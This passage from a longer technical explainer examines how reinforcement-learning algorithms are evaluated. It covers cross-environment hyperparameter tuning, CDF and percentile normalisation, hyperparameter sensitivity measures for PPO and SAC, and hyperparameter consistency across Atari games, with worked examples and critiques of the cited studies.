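2. Normalise the scores, so that results from different environments can be averaged.
3. For each algorithm, pick the setting with the highest average over the environments.
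4. Run that one setting many more times in each environment, for example 100, and report these new results.

Three runs per setting are usually too few to find the best setting for a single environment. But with six environments, each setting's average includes 18 runs, so some of the noise cancels out.

The fresh runs in the last step matter because the setting with the best average score has usually been lucky. Suppose an algorithm has 48 equally good settings, and the scores of individual runs have a standard deviation of σ. The best of the 48 averages will overstate the true performance by about 1.3σ with three runs per setting, and by about 0.5σ with 18. New runs of the chosen setting remove this error, since the luck doesn't carry over.

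A small sweep can also pick the wrong setting. For DQN, Patterson and colleagues measured the gap in true performance between the best setting and the one the sweep selects. With ten or fewer runs, the gap was several times larger for per-environment tuning than for cross-environment tuning.

### CDF normalisation

A good CartPole agent earns hundreds of points per episode, while the best possible return in Cliffworld is −13. To average such scores, the benchmark uses a lightly modified version of a method by Jordan and colleagues (2020), who evaluated algorithms on randomly drawn settings instead of the best one. For each environment E, the experimenter pools the scores from all runs of all algorithms and settings. The normalised score of a run with score x is the share of the pool that it beats:

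CDF(x, E) = (number of scores in E's pool below x) / (size of the pool)

The name comes from the cumulative distribution function in statistics. A value of 0.25 is a poor result, because only a quarter of the runs did worse.

The table works through an invented example with eight runs per environment and two competing settings, A and B.

| Environment | Returns in the pool | Setting A | Setting B |
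|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 10, 15, 20, 40, 90, 150, 250, 280 | 250 beats 6 of 8: 0.75 | 20 beats 2 of 8: 0.25 |
| Cliffworld | −2,000, −900, −400, −100, −60, −40, −20, −15 | −400 beats 2 of 8: 0.25 | −100 beats 3 of 8: 0.375 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Setting A wins. If the experimenter averaged the raw returns instead, B would win, with −40 against −75, but only because returns in Cliffworld vary over a wider range.

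Normalised scores depend on which other runs are in the pool, though. Suppose a third algorithm is added, and its eight runs all score 12 in CartPole and −200 in Cliffworld. Setting A now beats 14 of 16 runs in CartPole and 2 of 16 in Cliffworld, so its average is still 0.50. Setting B beats 10 of 16 and 11 of 16, so its average rises to 0.66. B now ranks above A, although neither setting performs any differently. The scores are therefore meaningful only within one experiment, and a researcher can influence them by choosing which algorithms and settings to include.

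### Four algorithms and 360,000 runs

Patterson and colleagues needed to know the right answer before they could measure how often the procedure gives it, so they chose six environments small enough to run hundreds of times: CartPole, Mountain Car, Cliffworld, Puddle World, Lunar Lander and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part arm by applying force only at the middle joint.

Two of the four algorithms, DQN and a variant called DeepQ, use neural networks. DQN limits the influence of very large errors on its updates, while DeepQ uses the ordinary squared error. The other two, Q-learning and Expected Sarsa, use tile coding. Expected Sarsa is a version of Sarsa whose target averages over the possible next actions instead of using the one the agent takes.

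The sweep covered 48 settings for the neural networks, combining eight learning rates, two sizes for the store of past experience, and three intervals for refreshing the copy of the network that computes the targets. The tile-coded algorithms had 72 settings, combining eight learning rates, three numbers of tiles per grid, and three numbers of overlapping grids. With 250 runs of each setting in each environment, the data set contains 360,000 runs.

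The preprint *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used a constant ε of 0.1 for all four algorithms and did not tune exploration. It also avoided environments where exploration is especially hard, because these wouldn't help to tell the algorithms apart. The results therefore can't show whether one exploration schedule would work for all six problems, which was the main difficulty with MC-AIXI.

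### How often small studies rank the algorithms wrongly

The researchers treated the ranking from all 250 runs as correct. They then simulated 10,000 papers, each based on a small random sample of the runs, and counted how many had the four algorithms in the wrong order. The table gives the error rates when each algorithm is tuned separately for each environment.

| Runs per setting | Acrobot | Cliffworld | Mountain Car | Puddle World | Lunar Lander | CartPole |
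|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 54% | 22% | 18% | 16% | 7% |
| 10 | 31% | 19% | 9% | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| 30 | 22% | 14% | 7% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Many published studies use fewer than 30 runs, yet even with 30, more than a fifth of papers would get the order wrong on Acrobot. If errors in different environments are independent, a paper that reported all six rankings would get every one right only 12% of the time with 3 runs, 40% with 10 and 57% with 30. Some of these mistakes may be harmless, since two algorithms with almost equal scores are easy to put in the wrong order, but the table doesn't distinguish such near-ties from serious errors.

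Cross-environment tuning did far better, giving the correct ranking in all 10,000 simulated papers with only three runs per environment to choose each setting. Averaged over the six environments, that ranking was Expected Sarsa, Q-learning, DeepQ and DQN, from best to worst. The whole experiment would take 1,762 hours on one processor core, compared with 2,208 hours for per-environment tuning with ten runs. Patterson and colleagues estimated that renting the computing would cost about $40.

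However, this comparison favours the new method in two ways. First, the new method has to get only one overall ranking right, while the table counts errors in six separate rankings, and an average over six environments is less noisy than the result for any one of them. Second, the new method had 250 fresh runs for its final evaluation. Going by the running times in the paper (20 minutes for a neural network and 2 minutes for a tile-coded learner), the small sweep took 662 of the new method's 1,762 hours and the fresh runs took the other 1,100. Per-environment tuning used all of its 2,208 hours on its sweep.

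A researcher could also combine per-environment tuning with three runs per setting and 250 fresh runs of each winning setting. This would take the same 1,762 hours, because each algorithm still needs 250 runs in each environment, whether or not the environments share a setting. The paper gives no error rate for this design. It would probably still produce more errors on individual environments, since a poor setting often scores best over just three runs, but its overall ranking might be nearly as reliable.

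### Worse than random on two tasks

In an example experiment with three tuning runs and 250 evaluation runs, both tuning methods ranked the algorithms in the same order, but the learning curves were very different. DeepQ looked dependable when each environment had its own setting, but with one setting for all six, it did worse than a random policy on Cliffworld and Lunar Lander. That setting had the best average performance because it did well on the other four tasks.

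Neither the ranking nor the separately tuned curves show this failure, but someone who applies DeepQ to several tasks without retuning would encounter it.

All four algorithms performed worse with one setting for all six environments than with a setting tuned for each. The drop varied a lot between environments and between simulated papers, and reached almost 0.4 on the normalised scale from 0 to 1. (A later definition of hyperparameter sensitivity averages a similar difference over environments.) The tile-coded learners lost more than the neural networks. Patterson and colleagues attribute this to their larger sweep, 72 settings against 48, which gives per-environment tuning more options. That is plausible, but the best tile sizes may also differ more between tasks than the best network settings do.

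DQN's sensitivity to its learning rate is hard to see in tests on only Acrobot, CartPole and Mountain Car, a popular trio for small experiments. Many learning rates work on each of these tasks, and one that suits all three is easy to find. Many also work in Puddle World, but few of those are good for CartPole. On Lunar Lander, performance depends heavily on the learning rate. No single learning rate let DQN solve more than half of the six environments.

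### An average that describes no run

Patterson and colleagues ran DQN 250 times on CartPole with a public library's default settings and scored each run by its average return over 100,000 steps. About 70% of the runs clustered near 20, which is no better than random play, and about 30% clustered near 250. The mean is roughly 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 250 = 89, but hardly any runs scored close to it, as with DQN's average on Mountain Car.

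A small study of this agent could report almost anything. If every run scored exactly 20 or 250, an experiment with three runs would have four possible results:

| Successful runs out of three | Probability | Reported mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 20 |
| 1 | 44% | 97 |
| 2 | 19% | 173 |
| 3 | 3% | 250 |

If two researchers each ran the same agent three times, their means would differ by at least 77 points in about 65% of cases, a gap they could easily mistake for a difference between two algorithms. The error rate for CartPole in the earlier table is low despite this noise because those simulated papers compared tuned agents, which differed enough to outweigh it.

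The peaks also affect which setting counts as best. Among four learning rates for DQN on CartPole, 2^−10 had the best successful runs, 2^−7 had the mildest failures and 2^−9 had the highest mean. In Puddle World, the runs clustered around −600 and −200 at every learning rate. Lowering the learning rate made the good runs more common but no better. The mean would also rise if every run got slightly better, so only a plot of the individual runs can show which change occurred. CDF normalisation doesn't solve this problem, because it scores each run separately and the average still mixes successes with failures.

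### Two kinds of noise on 28 tasks

The larger demonstration concerned DDPG, an algorithm for tasks such as moving a robot's joints, where actions are sets of continuous numbers. DDPG explores by adding random noise to the action it currently prefers. Gaussian noise is independent at each step. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck (OU) noise starts from its previous value and drifts slowly back towards zero, so the agent keeps pushing in roughly the same direction for a while. DDPG's inventors used OU noise. Later researchers switched to Gaussian noise and wrote that it made no difference, but Patterson and colleagues knew of no careful test.

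They compared the two versions of DDPG on all 28 environments of the DM Control suite, a collection of simulated bodies with tasks such as walking, swimming and reaching for targets. The sweep covered 36 settings with three runs in each environment, so each setting's average came from 84 runs. The chosen setting then got 30 more runs per environment, 840 in all. Both versions ended up with the same setting.

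The averages did not differ meaningfully, even at the extremes of the confidence intervals. OU noise did better in 10 of the 28 environments, but its advantage was large only in Walker Run, where a two-legged figure has to run. According to the preprint, even that gap may arise because the shared setting is a compromise between tasks. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (2024) similarly reports that OU noise was generally better in its own environments, but by very little.

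Patterson and colleagues wrote that their study was "putting this debate to bed", but it does so only for the average over DM Control, not for every task. In *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022) had found a task where the type of noise determines whether the agent learns at all. They used a version of Mountain Car with continuous actions, in which pushing the car reduces the reward and reaching the top adds 100. An agent that never moves gets a return of 0, so it is easy to get stuck doing nothing. Untrained agents that acted purely on either Gaussian or OU noise had returns of about −30. But DDPG and two related algorithms solved the task when trained with OU noise and failed when trained with Gaussian noise. This is probably because the car has to build up speed by pushing one way for many steps, and Gaussian noise is independent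 at each step, so its effects mostly cancel out.

The two studies also tested different noise scales. Hollenstein and colleagues varied the scale from 0.1 to 1.7 and found it to be the most important choice in all their environments. Mountain Car benefited from large values, while a walking task needed very small ones. The DM Control sweep included only 0.05 and 0.1 because larger values had rarely worked well on most of its tasks. Selecting values by their average performance over 28 environments will naturally exclude those that help in only a few.

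Reducing the noise during training generally improved the learned policies and made results more consistent between runs. Hollenstein and colleagues list Acme, which the DM Control study used, among the libraries with no built-in way to do this. The DM Control study therefore compared two constant amounts of noise, and a schedule that reduced the noise might have improved either version of DDPG.

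### The choice of environments

All 10,000 simulated papers produced the same ranking. The simulation drew new runs for each paper, but always from the same six environments, so it shows that the result is repeatable on this set but not whether another set would give the same winner.

There is some reason to doubt that it would. Tile coding works best when the agent observes only a few numbers, as it does in four of the six environments, and the two tile-coded algorithms took first and second place. The preprint describes Acrobot as harder for tile coding and Lunar Lander as too large for it to represent well. On six tasks like Lunar Lander, the neural networks might well have ranked higher.

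In a much larger study, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared ten algorithms for offline learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. They drew thousands of random subsets from 57 data sets for continuous control. The winner on a subset of ten data sets differed from the winner on the full collection about 25% of the time, and with twenty data sets this fell to about 15%. For each of three algorithms, they could also find a subset of 10 to 12 data sets on which it clearly came first. All the algorithms had been tuned on each data set separately, so per-environment tuning does not prevent the choice of data sets from changing the winner.

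Patterson and colleagues accept that their benchmark inherits the biases of whoever picks the environments, but they argue that a mixed set at least penalises specialised designs. For example, they think layer normalisation, a neural network technique, strongly favours tasks where the agent sees images. If the set includes even one task without images, a design that depends on this technique scores worse there, and the designer can't hide this by retuning. A mixed set therefore keeps the benchmark from rewarding narrow designs, although the ranking is still only as general as the set. The procedure also works with any set of environments, so a researcher interested in exploration could apply it to tasks that test exploration.

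Settings can transfer badly to tasks they weren't tuned on. In one of their own experiments, they chose settings on two randomly selected environments and scored them on all six. This resembles a common practice with Atari games, where researchers may tune on five and report results on 57. Even with 100 tuning runs per setting and environment, the order of the algorithms varied widely. With three runs, only about 40% of simulated papers had the correct order, and the confidence interval for DQN's normalised score on Lunar Lander ran from 0.05 to 0.98. Tuning on four of the six environments with 100 runs reliably separated DeepQ from DQN, but not Q-learning from Expected Sarsa.

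The team presents this as a warning against tuning on a subset to save computation. The warning applies equally to using a winning setting on a seventh task. The benchmark scores each setting on the same environments used to select it, so it doesn't measure performance on a new environment.

### Sacrificed tasks and users who can tune

When scores are averaged, strong results in some environments can offset failure in others, as they did for DeepQ. Patterson and colleagues also tried choosing the setting with the highest score in its worst environment. The results were very similar and slightly more consistent, but performance on Lunar Lander still varied widely. For many settings, DQN's worst environment was CartPole and DeepQ's was Mountain Car, so these tasks largely determined the choice. In those cases, improving DQN on Acrobot would not have affected the choice.

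They also consider the sacrifice informative. If the best compromise fails on two tasks, the algorithm's designers should look for a version with one setting that works well across the tasks. This reply is fair as long as papers report each environment's score alongside the average.

A score with one shared setting can be too pessimistic for users who have the time and computing power to tune. To measure how much these users could gain, Omi and colleagues built a single default setting for each of six algorithms from the values that had worked best in other environments, then tested it on 25 environments they had left out. With a library's defaults, the average of the middle half of results was 0.47, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the recorded behaviour scores 1. The shared setting raised this average to 0.70 and full tuning for each environment raised it to 0.93, so the shared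 setting achieved half of the gain from full tuning.

These defaults transferred much better than the settings Patterson's team chose on two environments, probably because the defaults drew on far more tasks. But offline learning is also a different problem, with no exploration to tune.

Patterson and colleagues describe per-environment tuning as a way to see an algorithm's ideal behaviour, and their own method as a way to estimate how it might do without an extensive search. They don't claim that everyone should stop tuning. They also admit that the benchmark can't fully prevent gaming. A team still has an advantage if it tries many versions of its favoured algorithm or gives it a larger sweep than its rivals, and well-funded laboratories can do more of this.

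### One configuration per domain

The case for shared settings is especially strong in offline learning, because the user may have no safe way to test a policy before deploying it. Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis*, therefore used one configuration for each of three domains. The domains were simulated walking and running (MuJoCo, nine data sets), maze navigation (AntMaze, six) and kitchen tasks (Kitchen, three). They argue that tuning on each data set gives overly optimistic results, since it relies on test scores that a real user wouldn't have.

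Most of the methods Zhao and Chen compared build on Implicit Q-Learning (IQL). One of its main hyperparameters, the expectile level, controls how far the estimated value of a state leans towards the best actions in the data. They set it to 0.7 for MuJoCo and Kitchen and 0.9 for AntMaze. They set a second hyperparameter, which controls how strongly the policy favours actions with high estimated values, to 3 for MuJoCo, 10 for AntMaze and 0.5 for Kitchen.

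The table compares the total scores the methods' inventors reported with those Zhao and Chen obtained under the shared settings. IDQL is a version of IQL with a more flexible policy, and ACTIVE combines several value estimates.

| Method | MuJoCo, reported | MuJoCo, shared settings | Kitchen, reported | Kitchen, shared settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 692.6 | 693.1 | 159.8 | 173.5 |
| IDQL | 739.2 | 738.7 | – | 197.4 |
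| ACTIVE | 747.5 | 734.7 | 213.2 | 183.5 |

IQL and IDQL performed about as well under shared settings as originally reported, but ACTIVE did worse. On MuJoCo, ACTIVE had the higher reported score of the two leading methods, but IDQL scored higher under shared settings. That difference is only four points over nine data sets, which could easily be noise with five runs each. ACTIVE's drop on Kitchen is much larger and comes entirely from one data set, where its score fell from 73.2 to 42.0. Zhao and Chen could reproduce ACTIVE's reported performance with task-specific settings, so they attribute the drop to its dependence on tuning.

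Zhao and Chen's protocol is less even-handed than the cross-environment benchmark in one respect. Patterson's team gave each algorithm its own best shared setting, while Zhao and Chen took their settings from earlier work on IQL and IDQL. Those settings may suit IQL and IDQL better than ACTIVE, and Zhao and Chen's own method builds on the same two. The protocol is also only partly general, since it uses three configurations for 18 data sets. A user would know which one to try first on a new maze, but not on a task outside the three domains.

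## How much of a PPO score comes from per-environment tuning

Every algorithm in the six-task benchmark lost performance when it had to use one setting for all the tasks, and some lost more than others. Much of the recent work on measuring this loss concerns PPO, the widely used policy-learning method that reached about the same maximum score as Q-learning in the AIQ test.

### What a sensitivity curve leaves out

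A sensitivity curve plots performance against the value of one hyperparameter. For the learning rate, the curve usually has a hump, since very small and very large values both lead to poor performance. A wide hump means the exact value hardly matters.

Curves become hard to use when an algorithm has several hyperparameters. With four hyperparameters and five values for each, drawing a curve for one of them means fixing the other three, which can be done in 125 ways. That makes 500 curves per environment. A researcher who plots only the curves at default values may not notice that the hump moves when another setting changes.

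Modern algorithms have far more than four hyperparameters. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) counted 3 for tabular Q-learning, 16 for DQN, 24 for PPO, 25 for Rainbow (DQN with several later improvements) and 41 for DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment. These rough counts leave out the size and shape of the networks, and the 3 for Q-learning doesn't include the starting values in the table. With five values for each hyperparameter, Q-learning would have 125 possible settings and DQN about 150 billion.

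The curve of performance against a hyperparameter's value also differs between environments. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) found pronounced U-shaped curves in HalfCheetah, where a two-legged simulated body learns to run, but stable performance across most values in the simpler InvertedPendulum. Even if two environments each have a wide range of good learning rates, those ranges may not overlap, in which case no single learning rate suits both.

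### Best in each environment minus best overall

Adkins and colleagues measure sensitivity as the performance an algorithm gains from per-environment tuning. They first put the scores on a common scale. For each environment, they collect the average scores of all algorithms and settings, and find the 5th and 95th percentiles, p₅ and p₉₅. A setting h with an average score of p in environment e then has the normalised score

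Γ(e, h) = (p − p₅) / (p₉₅ − p₅)

If p₅ is 100 and p₉₅ is 2,100, a score of 1,600 becomes 0.75 and a score of 2,300 becomes 1.1. This scaling preserves the relative size of the gaps between scores, whereas the CDF method in the six-task benchmark keeps only their order. Using percentiles instead of the lowest and highest scores makes the scale less dependent on a few extreme results. Like the CDF scale, it still depends on which runs are in the pool.

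An algorithm's hyperparameter sensitivity is then

Φ = (average over environments of the best Γ in each) − (best average Γ of any single setting)

Adkins and colleagues call the first part the per-environment tuned score and the second the cross-environment tuned score. Suppose an algorithm has three settings and a researcher tests it in two environments.

| Setting | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
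|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

Tuning for each environment separately selects setting A in the first and setting B in the second, for an average score of 0.95. The best single setting is C, which averages 0.70. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.25, so about a quarter of the tuned score depends on changing settings between environments.

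The measured sensitivity depends on which settings the grid includes. Without setting C, the best single setting would average 0.60 and the sensitivity would rise to 0.35, even though the algorithm is the same. Adding a setting can also raise the sensitivity. A fourth setting that scored 1.2 and 0.1 on the two environments would raise the per-environment tuned score to 1.05. C would remain the best single setting, so the sensitivity would again be 0.35.

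The sensitivity score also depends on which environments are included. Adding a third environment where every setting scores 1.0 would lower the original sensitivity from 0.25 to 0.17. Adkins and colleagues warn that someone could add easy environments like this to make an algorithm look less sensitive. They expect normalisation to counteract this somewhat, because it stretches small differences in an easy environment.

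Noise tends to inflate measured sensitivity. The first part of the formula takes the best result separately in each environment, so lucky runs raise it more than they raise the second part. For example, an algorithm with 625 equally good settings has a true sensitivity of zero. If its normalised scores have a standard deviation of σ between runs, its measured sensitivity across five environments would be about 1σ with three runs per setting and 0.12σ with 200.

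### Six changes to PPO

PPO trains two neural networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the return from each state. An action's advantage is how much the return after it exceeds the critic's estimate. If the advantage is positive, PPO makes the action more likely.

Adkins and colleagues tested ordinary PPO and six variants that rescale some of the numbers PPO learns from. Several of these rescaling methods come from DreamerV3, and researchers had expected them to make tuning easier. Rewards in one task may be a hundred times larger than in another, so a learning rate that suits the first task may be too small for the second. Putting the numbers on a similar scale should let one learning rate work for both.

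The team tuned four hyperparameters: the actor's learning rate, the critic's learning rate, the entropy coefficient and λ. The entropy coefficient sets how strongly the actor is rewarded for keeping its choices random, so its role is similar to that of ε. λ sets the balance in the learning targets between rewards the agent received and the critic's estimates. Five values for each hyperparameter gave 625 settings. The team ran every setting 200 times for each of seven algorithms in each of five environments, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs of 3 million steps each.

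The environments were Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d, all from the physics simulator Brax. In each, a simulated body learns to move. The table gives the settings that Adkins and colleagues list for ordinary PPO, which are apparently the best settings for each environment.

| Environment | λ | Entropy coefficient | Actor learning rate | Critic learning rate | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
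| Ant | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 39 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 2,312 |
| Hopper | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 1,003 |
| Swimmer | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 33 |
| Walker2d | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 761 |

No two environments share all their settings, which is also true of MC-AIXI's nine problems. Three of the five tasks use a λ of 0.9, the highest value tested, so a wider grid might have found better settings for them.

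### Higher scores with a worse shared setting

Adkins and colleagues compare the variants on a plot they call the performance-sensitivity plane. The horizontal axis is sensitivity and the vertical axis is the per-environment tuned score. Ordinary PPO is at the centre, on a diagonal line with a slope of 1. An algorithm above and to the left of PPO scores higher and is less sensitive.

Sensitivity is the per-environment tuned score minus the cross-environment score, so every point on the diagonal has the same cross-environment score as PPO. Variants above the line score higher than PPO when each uses its best single setting, and variants below it score lower. The last column of the following table uses this relationship.

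| Variant | What it changes | Per-environment tuned score | Sensitivity | Best single setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage normalisation by batch | Subtracts the batch's mean advantage and divides by its standard deviation | Higher | Higher, by less | Better |
| Advantage percentile scaling | Divides advantages by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of estimated returns | Higher | Higher, by more | Worse |
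| Percentile scaling with a lower bound | The same, but never divides by less than a minimum | Higher | Higher, by more | Worse |
| Symlog of value targets | Compresses the critic's targets, for example from 1,000 to 6.9 | Lower | Perhaps slightly higher | Worse |
| Observation normalisation | Puts the networks' inputs on a standard scale | About the same | Perhaps slightly lower | Unclear |
| Symlog of observations | Compresses the networks' inputs | About the same | Perhaps slightly lower | Unclear |

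None of the six PPO variants both raised the score and lowered sensitivity. All three ways of rescaling advantages raised both the score and sensitivity, and the two versions of percentile scaling raised sensitivity by more than the score. Percentile scaling would therefore appear to improve PPO if each algorithm were tuned separately for every environment, but ordinary PPO would do better with one setting for all five tasks.

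The listed settings are also evidence against the idea that rescaling makes one learning rate work everywhere. With either version of percentile scaling, the best actor learning rate was 0.01 in Swimmer and 0.00001 in Hopper, a thousandfold difference. For ordinary PPO, the best rates spanned only a tenfold range. But several settings may perform almost equally well in an environment, so the difference between two environments' best settings is weak evidence by itself.

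Adkins and colleagues suggest that compressing the critic's targets may have failed because rewards in these environments are too similar in size. That explanation isn't very convincing, since PPO's best average returns range from 33 to 2,312. Compression did worst in Ant, where the listed return fell from 39 to 9. It did slightly better than ordinary PPO in Hopper and Swimmer.

They repeated the analysis five times, leaving out a different environment each time, and the variants mostly kept their positions relative to PPO. The analysis favours settings that occasionally diverge, meaning that learning breaks down numerically. The team excluded a setting if more than 10% of its runs diverged, but otherwise averaged only the runs that didn't, so the score leaves out failures that a user would sometimes get.

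### How many hyperparameters need tuning

Two algorithms can be equally sensitive even if one needs only a new learning rate for each environment and the other needs new values for a dozen interacting hyperparameters. Adkins and colleagues distinguish these cases with a second measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality. It is the smallest number of hyperparameters a user has to tune per environment to get 95% of the fully tuned score, with the rest left at their values from the best single setting.

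Suppose the best single setting scores 0.70 and full tuning scores 0.95, which puts the threshold at about 0.90. If tuning only the learning rate raises the score to 0.80 and tuning only the exploration rate raises it to 0.75, neither reaches the threshold. If tuning both gives 0.95, the effective dimensionality is 2. A researcher who already has results for the whole grid can calculate this without extra runs, but the number of subsets to check doubles with each added hyperparameter.

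Tuning λ per environment improved ordinary PPO more than tuning any other single hyperparameter. The best pair to tune was λ and the entropy coefficient, and the best three added the critic's learning rate. Tuning only the learning rates would therefore have missed the most useful choices. With percentile scaling, the critic's learning rate became the most important hyperparameter.

With percentile scaling, users also had to tune more hyperparameters to come close to its full performance. It outperformed ordinary PPO only after users tuned enough of them for each environment. The version with a lower bound got more of its performance from tuning just one or two, even though both versions are in the same region of the plane.

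The measure doesn't show which hyperparameters to tune in a new environment. In their study of offline learning, Omi and colleagues found that the learning rate's importance varied substantially between data sets. They also found that, on 49 data sets, IQL ranked below BCQ, another offline method, when both used published or recommended settings, but above it after the team tuned both.

### From simulated bodies back to toy tasks

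The Brax tasks are much larger than the toy problems in the earlier comparisons. A Brax agent controls several joints with continuous actions, and each run lasted 3 million steps, compared with 100,000 for DQN on CartPole. Each run still took only about 32 seconds, because the simulator and the learner ran on the same chip. The whole study took about 4.5 years of computing on a single graphics processor.

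The two measures apply unchanged to toy tasks, and a laptop could compute them for tabular Q-learning in a few gridworlds. The PPO variants may rank differently on toy tasks, however. In CartPole, for instance, every step earns the same reward, so methods for handling different reward sizes have less to correct.

*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) applied the sensitivity measure to 14 tasks. The seven with continuous actions are six Brax tasks and Pendulum, in which the agent swings up a pole and balances it. The other seven are CartPole, Acrobot, Mountain Car and four simplified Atari games. The paper mainly studied Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which has an actor and a critic, like PPO, but also learns from stored experience.

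They divided each algorithm's sensitivity by its per-environment tuned score, because an algorithm that scores only 0.3 after tuning can't lose more than 0.3, so it may look insensitive. By this measure, choosing a different setting for each continuous task accounted for 38% of PPO's tuned score, compared with 18% for SAC and 14% for a variant of SAC that learns from longer stretches of stored experience.

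That figure depends on several choices. Kleuker and colleagues drew settings at random from a region centred on good settings for SAC, which may have put PPO at a disadvantage. They did about 27,000 training runs (200 to 300 for each algorithm on each task), compared with 125,000 in Adkins and colleagues' study, so noise could account for more of the measured sensitivity. They also set zero at the lowest achievable return. The shares would have been larger if they had set it at the score of random play and that score was above the minimum.

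On the seven discrete-action tasks, the share was roughly 20–30% for SAC and three of its variants, so the smaller tasks didn't reduce SAC's dependence on tuning.

Kleuker and colleagues also tested each task with the setting that had the best average on the other tasks. On continuous tasks, PPO kept less than half of its tuned score, while the best variant of SAC kept about 75%. The loss in score is never smaller than with a single setting chosen on all the tasks. The setting chosen without a task does at least as well on the others, so if it also did better on the omitted task, it would have been chosen when all the tasks were included.

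*Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) tuned PPO to park a simulated car in a perpendicular space. The same settings worked for diagonal parking but failed for parallel parking, even with an adjusted reward. Getting similar performance on parallel parking required changing the learning rate, using larger batches and more stored experience, and training for longer.

Sensitivity can vary just as much between small tasks. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) trained PPO with nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes over each batch. The worst combination kept 54% of the best one's gain over a baseline score on Lunar Lander and 92% on Acrobot. For a method that learns from comparisons between outcomes instead of numerical rewards, the figures were 89% and 74%, so PPO was more sensitive on Lunar Lander but less sensitive on Acrobot. An earlier sweep with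 three seeds suggested that the comparison method was the least sensitive overall, but a planned test with ten seeds didn't support this.

This measure differs from Φ because it compares the best and worst settings within one task. An algorithm could do badly with its worst setting in every environment and still have a Φ of zero, if a single setting is best in all of them.

### Atari games and longer training

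Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, studied whether hyperparameter values that work well still do so when the game, the algorithm or the amount of training changes. They trained two relatives of DQN on 26 Atari games, in 108,000 runs. The short runs lasted 100,000 steps and the long ones 10 million (40 million frames, since the agent acts once every four frames).

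One of the two algorithms shows why the amount of training matters. SimPLe had beaten Rainbow when both had only 100,000 steps. Other researchers then changed only Rainbow's hyperparameters to suit short runs, and this version, Data Efficient Rainbow (DER), beat SimPLe.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues measure consistency with what they call the Tuning Hyperparameter Consistency (THC) score. It is calculated separately for each hyperparameter:

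1. Rank its values by performance in each situation, such as each game. Values with overlapping confidence intervals get averaged ranks.
2. For each value, take the difference between its highest and lowest rank, and divide by the number of values minus one.
3. Average the results over all the values.

In one of their examples, a hyperparameter has three values, with ranks of (1, 1, 2, 1, 3), (2, 3, 2, 3, 2) and (3, 2, 2, 2, 1) across five games. The differences between each value's highest and lowest ranks are 2, 1 and 2. Dividing these by 2, the largest possible difference, gives 1, 0.5 and 1, which average to a THC score of 0.83. A score near zero means that the ranking hardly changes between games, and a high score suggests that the hyperparameter needs retuning. The score is high here although the first value is the best in three of the five games, because a single bad game can widen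 a value's range. The score also doesn't reflect how much performance changes when two values swap ranks.

Scores were below 0.5 between the two algorithms and highest between games. Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that good values mostly transfer between algorithms, but mostly don't transfer between amounts of training, and don't transfer between games. However, part of this pattern comes from the formula, because the range of ranks can grow but not shrink as situations are added, and the study had 26 games but only two algorithms. For a hyperparameter with five values and no ties, random rankings would give an average of 0.4 between two algorithms and almost 1 across 26 games. Even exactly opposite rankings would give only 0.6 between two algorithms.

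The individual results are stronger evidence. The table shows values that changed places between short and long training.

| Hyperparameter | 100,000 steps | 40 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between network updates | 1 is best, 6 does poorly | 6 does much better than 1 |
| Number of actual rewards in each learning target | About 10 is best | Lower values are best, down to 1 for DER |
| Width of the image-processing layers, relative to the default | 0.25 is worst | 0.25 is best |
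| Adam's ε, a small constant in the optimiser (unrelated to exploration) | Below 0.00015 is best | 0.015 is best |

The differences between games were also large. For one algorithm in the long runs, a batch size of 4 was best in Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Seaquest, and worst in nearly all the other games. In Gopher, shortening DER's n-step return from 10 steps to 1 multiplied its score by about 28, and lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 multiplied it by 4.5. For DER, 0.99 was the best discount factor in 12 games but the worst in Private Eye.

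Atari researchers already reduce the need for tuning by changing the environment. Castro (2025) explains in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that they usually clip every reward to between −1 and 1 so that one learning rate can work across games. But the agent then can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. Castro also compared DQN with Rainbow on different subsets of the games and found that which agent ranked higher depended on the subset.

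The experiments by Obando-Ceron and colleagues don't establish their suggestion that one set of hyperparameters "will never suffice" for strong performance in all environments, because they appear to vary one hyperparameter at a time around the defaults. They show, for example, that the best batch size differs between games when the other settings stay fixed. One combination could still do well in all 26 games without being the best in any of them, like the setting that scored 0.7 in both environments in the earlier example.

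## Counting the cost of tuning as part of the algorithm

Adkins and colleagues measured how much per-environment tuning adds to a score, but they had to run the full grid of settings first. In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) proposed a more direct approach that treats the choice of settings as part of the algorithm. They wanted to find algorithms that do well in many environments with little or no tuning for each one. If two algorithms perform equally well after tuning, the one that needs less searching should score higher.

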